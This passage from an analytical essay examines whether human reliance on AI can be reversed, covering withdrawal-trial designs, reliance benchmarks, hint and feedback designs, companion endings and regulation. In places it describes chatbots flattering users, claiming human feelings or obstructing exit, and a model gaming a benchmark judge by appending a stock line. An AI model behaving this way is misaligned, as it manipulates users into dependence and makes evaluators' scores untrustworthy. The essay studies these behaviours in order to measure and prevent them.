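Testing handlers on their first day without AI and again after a week helps to separate lost skill from the surprise of losing a familiar tool. To find out how much money handlers would need to give up AI for a week, the researchers could ask each of them to name an amount, then draw one at random and pay it to anyone who had asked for less, in return for a week without AI. Handlers would have no reason to ask for more than they needed, because they could only miss a payment they would have accepted. Those who had worked without AI all year would first try it in month 16, when they could choose whether to use it. Curiosity would raise their use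 at first, so the researchers should exclude the first few weeks of that period from the analysis.

If the year-long users recovered their skills by week 12 and then used AI no more than the others, their reliance was not self-entrenching, however badly they did on the first day. If they recovered fully but still used AI much more than the others, something other than lost skill was causing their continued reliance.

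The trial would be large, but not unreasonably so. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations normally takes about 175 people per group. With offices of 20 people, and 5% of the variation in skill coming from differences between offices, it takes about 340 per group, or roughly 1,000 across the three groups. Detecting the effect of the coaching could take more people.

The bigger problem would be keeping people in the trial and off AI, which both METR and Shen and Tamkin found hard. The handlers who depended on AI most might leave in month 13. The researchers would have to follow up with those who left too, and count their leaving as evidence about willingness to stop.

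A trial with people who rely on AI for emotional support would need more care. Some users of companion apps have become suicidal after losing access, so researchers should not cut off dependent users for three months. A safer trial would recruit people who already wanted to stop, let them taper off with support available, and record whom they turned to after a bad day.

### Tests that score the model's replies

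Developers and outside researchers do already evaluate AI systems for some kinds of unhealthy reliance. Most of these evaluations involve no human users.

OpenAI introduced a test for emotional reliance in October 2025, described in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. An AI model grades whether ChatGPT's replies break the company's rules on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment. The August version of GPT-5 passed 50.7% of the time and the October version 97.6%. OpenAI then made emotional reliance part of its safety review before a release, according to the *GPT-5.1 System Card*.

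A harder version uses simulated users, whose messages adapt to the model's replies and are meant to draw out bad ones. The score is the share of the model's messages that follow the rules. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, five successive models scored 0.857, 0.953, 0.985, 0.915 and 0.953, so newer models did not always do better. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update from August, the two new versions scored 0.961 and 0.965, while the model they replaced had scored 0.989. OpenAI considers the larger version's score comparable to the old model's, and saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the new models with real users. On a separate test for users under 18, the new versions scored 0.921 and 0.927. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that its next flagship had improved on both tests.

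These scores are calculated per message, so the share of conversations with at least one lapse can be much higher. If a model breaks the rules in 3.9% of its messages and the lapses occur at random, 55% of conversations with 20 replies will contain at least one. Lapses probably cluster, which would make the true figure lower. The test conversations are also deliberately difficult, and OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

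The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, objects that such tests measure only whether the model broke a policy, not whether the reply helped or harmed the user, which is what matters. A simulated user can't show whether a reply did either, because it has no friends to lose and can't become lonelier over time.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) sends an AI system 3,000 simulated queries and scores six behaviours, including whether it encourages learning, leaves important decisions to the user and keeps social boundaries. An AI grader starts each reply at 10 points and deducts for faults. In one example, a statistics student asked why a measure of fit kept falling as they added variables to a model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested an experiment and asked guiding questions, which scored 10, while Claude 3 Haiku explained the answer outright and scored 0.

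The 25 models tested showed low to moderate support for users' agency, and more capable models were not consistently better. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at respecting users' unusual values.

The learning test comes closest to measuring whether an AI system protects people's skills, but its simulated student asks the AI not to give the answer directly. A model can therefore score well by following instructions, and its score is weak evidence of how it would respond to a student who just wants the answer, as many did in the Turkish school experiment.

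*INTIMA*, a companionship benchmark, tests how models respond to affection and distress. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) built it by studying 53 Reddit posts about AI companions and turning the patterns they found into 368 prompts covering 31 behaviours. They collected one reply to each prompt from each of four models. An AI judge rated how far each reply encouraged companionship, for example by flattering the user or claiming human feelings, and how far it set boundaries, for example by suggesting the user talk to other people.

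All four models encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries, Google's Gemma-3 most and Microsoft's Phi-4 least. Presenting the AI as better than people, the trait most relevant to human alternatives, was the rarest. Few replies did this, and the judge usually rated those that did as mild. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to resist being treated as a person when users talked about love or friendship, but it was among the least likely to set boundaries when users disclosed problems such as anxiety and depression.

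A single reply to a single prompt is weak evidence, since the same model may answer differently the next time. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) applies the same categories to conversations in which a simulated person discloses something private, and uses three AI judges instead of one. All three disagreed with one another in only about 1.6% of cases. That makes the ratings more dependable, but they still cover only replies to simulated people.

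INTIMA also counts follow-up questions against a model if they prolong a conversation beyond what the user needed to know. This is reasonable for a chatbot that always prolongs conversations, but a good friend asks such questions too. An evaluator can't tell from the reply alone whether the question led the user to call their sister or to keep talking to the chatbot late into the night.

### Reading real conversations

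In the Anthropic study *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million real users' conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They used AI models to classify the conversations so that the researchers did not have to read private messages. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

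Conversations rarely reveal what someone truly values, so the study mainly measured the potential for these harms. Severe potential was most common for distorted beliefs, appearing in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. Signs that harm had actually happened, such as a user regretting a message the AI had written, were rarer. They appeared in 0.048% of conversations for distorted beliefs and 0.018% for actions. Sharma and colleagues regard these figures as lower bounds, because people who regret following advice may not return to say so.

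The study also rated "reliance and dependency", which it treats as making disempowerment more likely. The scale runs from using AI as one tool among many, through discomfort and then distress without it, to being unable to function without it. Severe reliance appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations, but was less common than severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, which appeared in roughly 1 in 300.

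This is the only one of the evaluations that rates a real person's state, and its scale describes how the person manages without AI. But the ratings are based on conversations in which the person was using AI. Someone who writes "I can't get through my day without you" might cope well without it, and a programmer who can no longer debug alone has no reason to mention that while asking for a fix.

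The definition also leaves out most of the skill loss that concerns engineers and doctors. Sharma and colleagues state that disempowerment "concerns outcomes, not capacities", and that losing a skill counts only if the person needed it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. Losing the ability to steer by the stars after getting GPS would not count. The definition suits their purpose, but it means the low rate in software development is no evidence that programmers could manage without AI.

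One pattern resembles self-entrenching reliance. In a group of conversations about romance, people asked the AI 50 to 100 times or more what message to send next, and used its wording with little or no change. The AI-written summary adds that they did this "without developing independent communication capacity". Nobody knows whether these people could write their own messages before, or whether they can now.

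Because of privacy limits, the researchers could study only single conversations and could not follow users over time. Among conversations that users chose to rate, they found that moderate and severe cases rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The people rating conversations may have changed over that period, so the rise doesn't show that individual users became more dependent.

| Evaluation | Scores the model's replies? | Scores the user's state? | Measures change over time? |
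|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's emotional-reliance test | Yes, across a simulated conversation | No | Only within the conversation |
| Sturgeon and colleagues' HumanAgencyBench | Yes, one reply at a time | No | No |
| Kaffee and colleagues' INTIMA | Yes, one reply at a time | No | No |
| Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude | Yes | Yes, as it appears in one conversation | Across all users, but not for any one person |

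None of them measures unaided performance, recovery, willingness to stop or the survival of human alternatives.

### Testing in minutes what takes months

The gap exists partly because a developer can run a benchmark in an afternoon, while the insurance trial would take two years. The AI it tested would be replaced long before the trial ended. ChatGPT's everyday model received updates in May, June and August 2026. The June version lasted about six weeks, which is shorter than the trial's withdrawal stage alone.

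Someone who uses ChatGPT for a year uses more than one model, so any skill they lose can't be attributed to a single model. Reversibility also depends on things outside the model, such as whether an employer allows time for practice and whether the person had close friends to begin with. The same model could make a lonely student badly dependent without harming a retired teacher, so the question "How reversible is reliance on GPT-5.6?" may have no answer.

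Researchers could get around part of this problem by testing features instead of models. With every new version, developers must decide whether an assistant gives full answers or hints, and how warm it sounds. Kirk and colleagues varied the warmth of a single model over a month, and their findings about warmth remained relevant after Meta released its next model. Such trials can also use a model with downloadable weights, which no company can change halfway through.

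Companies could also treat each outage as a small withdrawal test, like the one the customer-support workers experienced. A company that regularly recorded how its staff coped would build up a history of their unaided performance across many versions of the AI, though an hour-long outage would not help measure recovery.

### Whether proxies are good enough

Until such studies exist, imperfect proxies are the only measures available. The best argument for using them is that developers can act on the results. The two GPT-5 versions that scored 50.7% and 97.6% were seven weeks apart, and waiting for a two-year trial would have left the worse one in use. Nobody needs a trial to see that a chatbot shouldn't discourage a lonely person from calling a friend. A benchmark can also show that a new version is worse before it is released. And developers control a chatbot's replies more directly than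 any other part of the problem.

Medicine relies on proxies too. Doctors treat high blood pressure in patients who feel fine because long trials have shown that lowering it prevents strokes. But proxies can fail badly without such trials. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, assuming this would save lives. When researchers ran a large trial, more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo.

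The reliance benchmarks have not had that check. Nobody has shown that people who use a model scoring 0.98 find it easier to stop than people who use one scoring 0.90. We can't safely assume they do, because warmth in Kirk and colleagues' trial raised demand for AI companionship without measurably harming social health. A score for warmth might therefore predict people's willingness to stop without predicting whether they have human alternatives.

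A proxy also becomes less reliable once developers train their models to do well on it. A chatbot could learn to add "but do talk to your friends" to every reply, which would raise its score with the judge even though users would soon skip the line. Sturgeon and colleagues discourage treating their benchmark as a score to maximise, and call for randomised trials. User ratings would be an even worse guide, because Sharma and colleagues found that people gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment.

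Current evaluations have no proxy for reversibility in skilled work. A coding assistant that writes correct code on request breaks no rule on emotional reliance, and INTIMA would not penalize it, even if its user forgot how to program.

Researchers can find out which proxies to trust by testing them in a randomized trial. They could pick two assistants with very different scores on a proxy, randomly assign people to use one or the other for three months, and then take both away. If the people with the better-scoring assistant recovered faster and still had someone to turn to, developers would have good reason to use that score for later versions. They would need to repeat the check occasionally, because the link between the score and these outcomes could weaken as models and users change.

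## Designs and rules meant to keep stopping possible

If people struggle to stop using an AI product, its developers could change when it gives answers, show users how much they are delegating, have them practice doing the work themselves, or plan for its use to end. Researchers have tested a few of these designs, mostly by measuring what people learned. In the tests described here, they didn't check whether people later found it easier to stop.

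### Hints before answers

An assistant can give a hint first and leave the user to finish the work. The best evidence for this design is the Turkish school experiment, in which students whose AI tutor gave hints did about as well on exams as students without AI. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have optional learning modes that work similarly.

Giving students hints doesn't always protect their learning. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) describes research on older tutoring software in which students who kept asking for hints until the answer appeared tended to learn less. It also cites evidence that withholding answers can discourage weaker students and make them rely on the system more.

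People can also switch to a less restrictive tool. Suppose a hint-only tutor prevents all the lost learning among students who keep using it, but 60% of students switch to an ordinary chatbot at home. The tutor then prevents only 40% of the loss overall. A milder design that kept 90% of students and prevented half the loss among them would prevent 45%.

Hints also burden some people more than others. A programmer with arthritis may use AI because typing hurts, and a tool that prompts them to try first makes them type more. Someone with dyslexia who needs to send an email may not want to practise spelling. An option to go straight to the answer would help both. Other users could choose it too, which would weaken the protection, but requiring people to prove a disability before turning off the hints would be worse.

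### Showing people how much they delegate

Maier and colleagues tested a way to reduce delegation without withholding answers. In August 2026, they had 704 British adults practise ten fraction problems online and then do six new ones without AI. Most participants had an assistant that gave guidance by default and the full answer only if they asked for it. Everyone saw the correct solution after each practice problem.

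The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups. One had no AI and another had only the assistant. A third group had the assistant and also got feedback from an AI model after each problem. The feedback described how the person had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their own understanding. A chart placed the work on a scale from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant". The feedback didn't tell anyone to use the assistant less.

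A fourth group earned points for doing more of the work. A correct answer was worth 10 points if they used no AI or only guidance, 5 if they asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they asked for the full answer. The points had no cash value. The fifth group got both the feedback and the points.

| Group | People | Practice problems on which they asked for the full answer | Score on the test without AI |
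|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | – | 65% |
| Assistant only | 137 | 18% | 62% |
| Assistant and feedback | 144 | 13% | 67% |
| Assistant and points | 138 | 15% | 58% |
| Assistant, feedback and points | 139 | 10% | 64% |

(The middle column leaves out the first problem, because people had not yet seen any feedback or points.)

Together, the two feedback groups asked for the full answer on about 12% of problems, compared with 16% for the two groups that had the assistant without feedback. The feedback groups also scored higher on the test, at about 66% compared with 60%. The points had no detectable effect on either measure.

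The evidence for the feedback is encouraging but not strong. Maier and colleagues announced in advance that they would use one-sided tests, which detect only an effect in the predicted direction and are easier to pass. Both results would narrowly miss the standard threshold on the more usual two-sided test. The feedback groups also did only about as well as people who had never had AI, so even with feedback, the assistant gave them no advantage.

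There may also have been no harm for the feedback to prevent. The group with only the assistant scored 3 points lower than the group without AI, which could easily be chance. Maier and colleagues suggest that having to ask for the full answer put people off. Fewer than 40% of the assistant-only group ever asked for it, whereas most of the AI users in Liu and colleagues' second fraction experiment said they mainly asked for answers. But Maier and colleagues had also told people that a test without AI was coming, which gave them a good reason to practise, while Liu and colleagues removed the assistant without warning.

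About 39% of the assistant-only group asked for at least one full answer, compared with 38% of the group with feedback alone. But people who had asked for the answer to one problem asked again on the next 70% of the time without feedback and 56% of the time with it. The feedback seems to have interrupted a habit as it was forming, although the analysis was exploratory and covered only a few minutes of use.

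People who could earn points used the assistant on 77% as many problems as the assistant-only group, but when they did use it, they asked for the full answer 63% of the time, compared with 51% for people with feedback alone. Discouraging all use of AI is a crude way to keep people practising, because it also discourages them from asking for useful hints.

Feedback burdens disabled users less than withholding answers does, because the answer is always available. Its main weakness may be that people get bored of it. People read ten messages in this experiment, but an accountant who saw one after every task would probably stop reading them, as people do with an AI agent's requests for approval. People might keep reading a monthly summary for longer, though nobody has tested one against feedback after each task.

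### Help that fades as skill grows

An assistant could give a beginner a lot of help at first and then gradually withdraw it. A coding assistant might write whole functions for a trainee in the first week, provide an outline in the fourth and only comment on the trainee's own code by the tenth. The trainee could get useful work done from the start but would have to do more of it alone each month.

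None of the experiments on learning reduced the help as people improved, so they don't show whether fading the help works better than hints alone. Fading it at the right speed would also require regular unaided tasks to measure the trainee's own ability, and these could double as small withdrawal tests.

It is harder to decide what an assistant should do when a trainee's skill drops. If the assistant does more of the work, it recreates the cycle in which people rely on AI more as they get worse. Trainees could also do badly on purpose to get more help. It might be better for the assistant to explain more without doing more of the work. Fading, the gradual withdrawal of help, also has little to offer experts, who already have the skill and need a way to keep it.

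### Scheduled practice without AI

The usual way to keep a skill is to use it. Rules require airline pilots to practise, and in the mathematical models even a small quota of unaided work can shorten recovery. The closest thing to a test with AI users comes from the radiotherapy staff who chose to plan some treatments by hand, but nobody compared their skills with those of colleagues who had stopped doing so.

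Practicing without AI may take less time than managers assume. If a treatment plan takes an hour by hand and 51 minutes with AI, a 15% saving, then making 20 plans with AI takes 17 hours. Making one of the 20 by hand adds 9 minutes, or about 0.9%, so a hospital would still keep nearly all of the time that AI saves. The hospital would have to test whether one plan in 20 is enough to maintain the skill.

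Some skills aren't worth the time it takes to practise them. A firm gains little by making its accountants add up columns of figures by hand when they could spend the time learning to recognise fraud. Any policy on practising skills without AI therefore needs a way to choose which skills to keep.

### Prompts to contact other people

For emotional support, contact with other people is the equivalent of practice. A chatbot can suggest that a lonely user call a friend, but current benchmarks don't measure whether the user does.

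The prototype screens in *"Death" of a Chatbot* first remind the user of kind or brave things they have done recently, then suggest contacting a friend they haven't spoken to for a while, and finally provide a space to write the message. Researchers could easily test this design by counting how many users sent a message and how many friends replied.

The prompt assumes the user has someone safe to contact. The researchers acknowledge that some people use AI companions because human relationships feel out of reach, or because they can't safely discuss their sexuality or gender identity at home. Telling a gay teenager to confide in hostile parents could do real harm. A support group might be a better suggestion, if the teenager can reach one.

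### Endings for AI companions

*"Death" of a Chatbot* is mainly about how people's relationships with AI companions end. The researchers collected posts from five Reddit communities, and about 308,000 of the posts still had text. An AI model picked out roughly 87,000 that might be about an ending, and the researchers analysed about 800 by hand. In a check of 500 posts, people found 50 about endings. The AI model found 41 of these and wrongly included 27 others, so reading the posts by hand was important.

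Users often thought of their AI companion as separate from the company that ran it. Those who believed an update had trapped or damaged the companion tended to keep trying to restore it. One wrote of being "addicted" to a "cyclical sequence of pain" of loading old conversations into a new system. People who had decided to leave were more likely to move on, even when leaving was painful.

The researchers turned these findings into four design principles:

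- **Closure:** make it clear that the relationship has ended, and let users end it themselves.
- **Restoration:** leave room for grief, but also help people turn to other parts of their lives.
- **Practice:** present role-play as a rehearsal for dealing with people, with clear labels and a visible way out.
- **Relatedness:** direct users towards human relationships instead of another companion.

In the prototypes, the companion looks like a cloud, to suggest from the start that it will not last. When the user shows signs of social confidence, such as contacting a friend despite feeling anxious, the app invites them to consider ending their relationship with the companion. The researchers also recommend changing models gradually, warning users in advance and letting them keep their conversations.

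Nobody has tested these designs. The evidence that endings go better when people choose them also has weaknesses. People who decide to leave may already have been less attached or had more support. The paper's table also lists repeated attempts to fix things as a common response to chosen endings too, which doesn't match its text.

Two of the proposals could work against their purpose. Saved conversations can help someone remember a relationship, but the user in the painful cycle kept loading such records into new systems. In one prototype, the companion suggests ending the relationship, although the researchers found that people did better when they had made the decision themselves. If a company schedules a breakup because its software rates the user as ready, it could feel much like any other withdrawal.

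Insisting that relationships with companions end could also be paternalistic. Through conversations with a companion, one user realised they were transgender, and the researchers cite this as a reason not to assume that researchers know what users need. An adult who enjoys a companion and understands the risks is entitled to keep it. A company that insisted on endings would probably lose customers to competitors that didn't.

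The breakup chatbot *overit* avoids most of these problems because it ends after one conversation, before users have time to organize their lives around it. Its trial didn't test whether the planned goodbye made any difference.

### What developers have committed to

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants the model to behave. It treats reliance as acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude can provide it unless the person has said they want to improve their own skills. Claude can also give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

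This standard is sensible, but it doesn't require that people remain able to stop. The accountant about to retire could reflect carefully, approve of relying on AI and then lose the ability to work without it. The standard also depends on what people know when they reflect. Someone who doesn't know how much skill they have lost may endorse reliance they would reject after an unaided test. "Would endorse on reflection" could mean reflection with that information, which would make the standard much stricter, but Claude rarely has the information either.

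OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which OpenAI describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as its formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI revised it in October 2026 around five values. One is human agency, but the foundation is faithfulness to what people intend. The user's instructions are ordinarily the clearest sign of that intent, and a student who asks for the answer has given a clear instruction.

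Respect for human agency could support keeping people able to stop relying on AI, since someone with no alternative has less control over their life. It could equally support letting people give up any skill they like. Naming agency as a value doesn't settle which matters more, and neither company's document specifies how much users should still be able to do without AI.

### The law in late 2026

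China has the most direct rules on emotional dependence. Its Interim Measures, in force since 15 July 2026, cover AI services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers may not design these services to replace social interaction or induce addiction. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and "must not obstruct exit through continued interaction". Providers must also give notice before closing a service, if they can.

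The Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interactive Services, translated into Japanese by City-Yuwa as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), require providers to give users a reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use. Providers must also prominently remind users who show signs of excessive dependence that they are talking to AI. The draft required providers to assess each user's level of dependence, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026), but the final text does not explicitly require this.

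Translations of the Measures differ on whether an app must both induce emotional dependency and damage relationships to break the rule. Latham & Watkins' version bans inducing emotional dependency "and damaging users' real interpersonal relationships", and City-Yuwa's translation is closer to this reading. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) has "or" instead of "and". If both are necessary, an app that made people want more AI companionship without harming their friendships, as the warm chatbots did in Kirk and colleagues' trial, might not break this rule.

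The Measures have already changed products. Quartz (2026) reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent moved to withdraw features for creating custom AI characters before the deadline. Those characters included romantic partners and study tutors. A rule against dependence therefore took companions away from people who may already have depended on them. The fines are small, at up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) when someone's life or health is harmed, but the authorities can also order a provider to shut the service down.

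California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, has been in force since January 2026 and requires much less. For users an operator knows are minors, it requires a notice at least every three hours that "reminds the user to take a break", according to ETO AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*. The notice must also state that the chatbot is not human. According to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, an earlier version would have required reminders every three hours for all users, and operators would have had to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use.

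From July 2027, chatbot operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but these reports won't show whether users can stop relying on chatbots. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed further laws to protect children, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

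Reminders that a chatbot is not human probably do little for people who are already attached. *"Death" of a Chatbot* quotes a married man who had uninstalled an app because he was spending too much time in its fictional world. He wrote, "I know she was just lines of code", but still felt broken. Reminders about the time are more promising, because people can lose track of it.

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include those used in hiring and in many medical devices. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Developers must design the systems so that these people can understand the systems' limits, override them and stop them. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late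 as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

| Rule | Duty most relevant to stopping | What that duty leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures | Let users leave easily | Tools for work and learning |
| California's SB 243 | Remind known minors to take breaks | Adults |
| EU AI Act | Use competent overseers who can stop the system | Uses that are not high-risk |

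The EU rule is the only one of the three about people's abilities. It could require a hospital to keep its reviewers skilled, since a reviewer who was competent at first may not be by the third year. But the Act doesn't specify a test of how well reviewers work without AI, so the hospital might rely on an old training certificate. Even a reviewer who can stop the system may have no way to treat patients without it.

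### Choosing which abilities to protect

It would be absurd to preserve every skill that AI might replace. A more selective rule would protect an ability if:

1. people need it to stay safe, to oversee the AI or to stop using it; and
2. nothing else could fill the gap in time.

Without the second condition, the rule would cover almost every delegated skill, because people need a skill to stop delegating it. An office worker who has forgotten how to spell can use a dictionary, so the rule doesn't cover their spelling. How far anyone should go to protect an ability also depends on who would be harmed by its loss. Compulsory measures may be fair if other people would be harmed, but information and optional help are more appropriate if the harm would fall only on an adult user.

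Staff in a radiotherapy department must be able to recognise a dangerous treatment plan, because a patient could be hurt before anyone else noticed. The hospital should test this skill regularly with planted errors, and staff shouldn't be able to opt out. But not everyone needs to be good at planning by hand. Suppose seven dosimetrists each make 118 plans a month with AI, or 826 in total, and a third are too urgent to wait for a long outage to end. That leaves about 275 urgent plans a month. If a dosimetrist who has stayed in practice can make 100 a month by hand, three are enough. The hospital could let the other four concentrate on checking, as long as it also trained replacements for the three.

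Suppose a 60-year-old widower talks to an AI companion every evening and has let two friendships lapse. The rule covers those friendships because he would need them if the app closed, and another app would not replace them. But he is the one taking the risk, so the company shouldn't limit his hours or end the relationship for his own good. It should let him leave without pleading with him to stay, and give him months of notice before closing the service. It could also show him how his use has grown and suggest people to contact, with an option to turn this off.

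Stricter limits would be easier to justify for a 13-year-old. Even a perfect exit button may not help the widower much, because his friends may have moved on. A weekly lunch club in his neighbourhood could do more to keep stopping possible than any change the company makes to the app.
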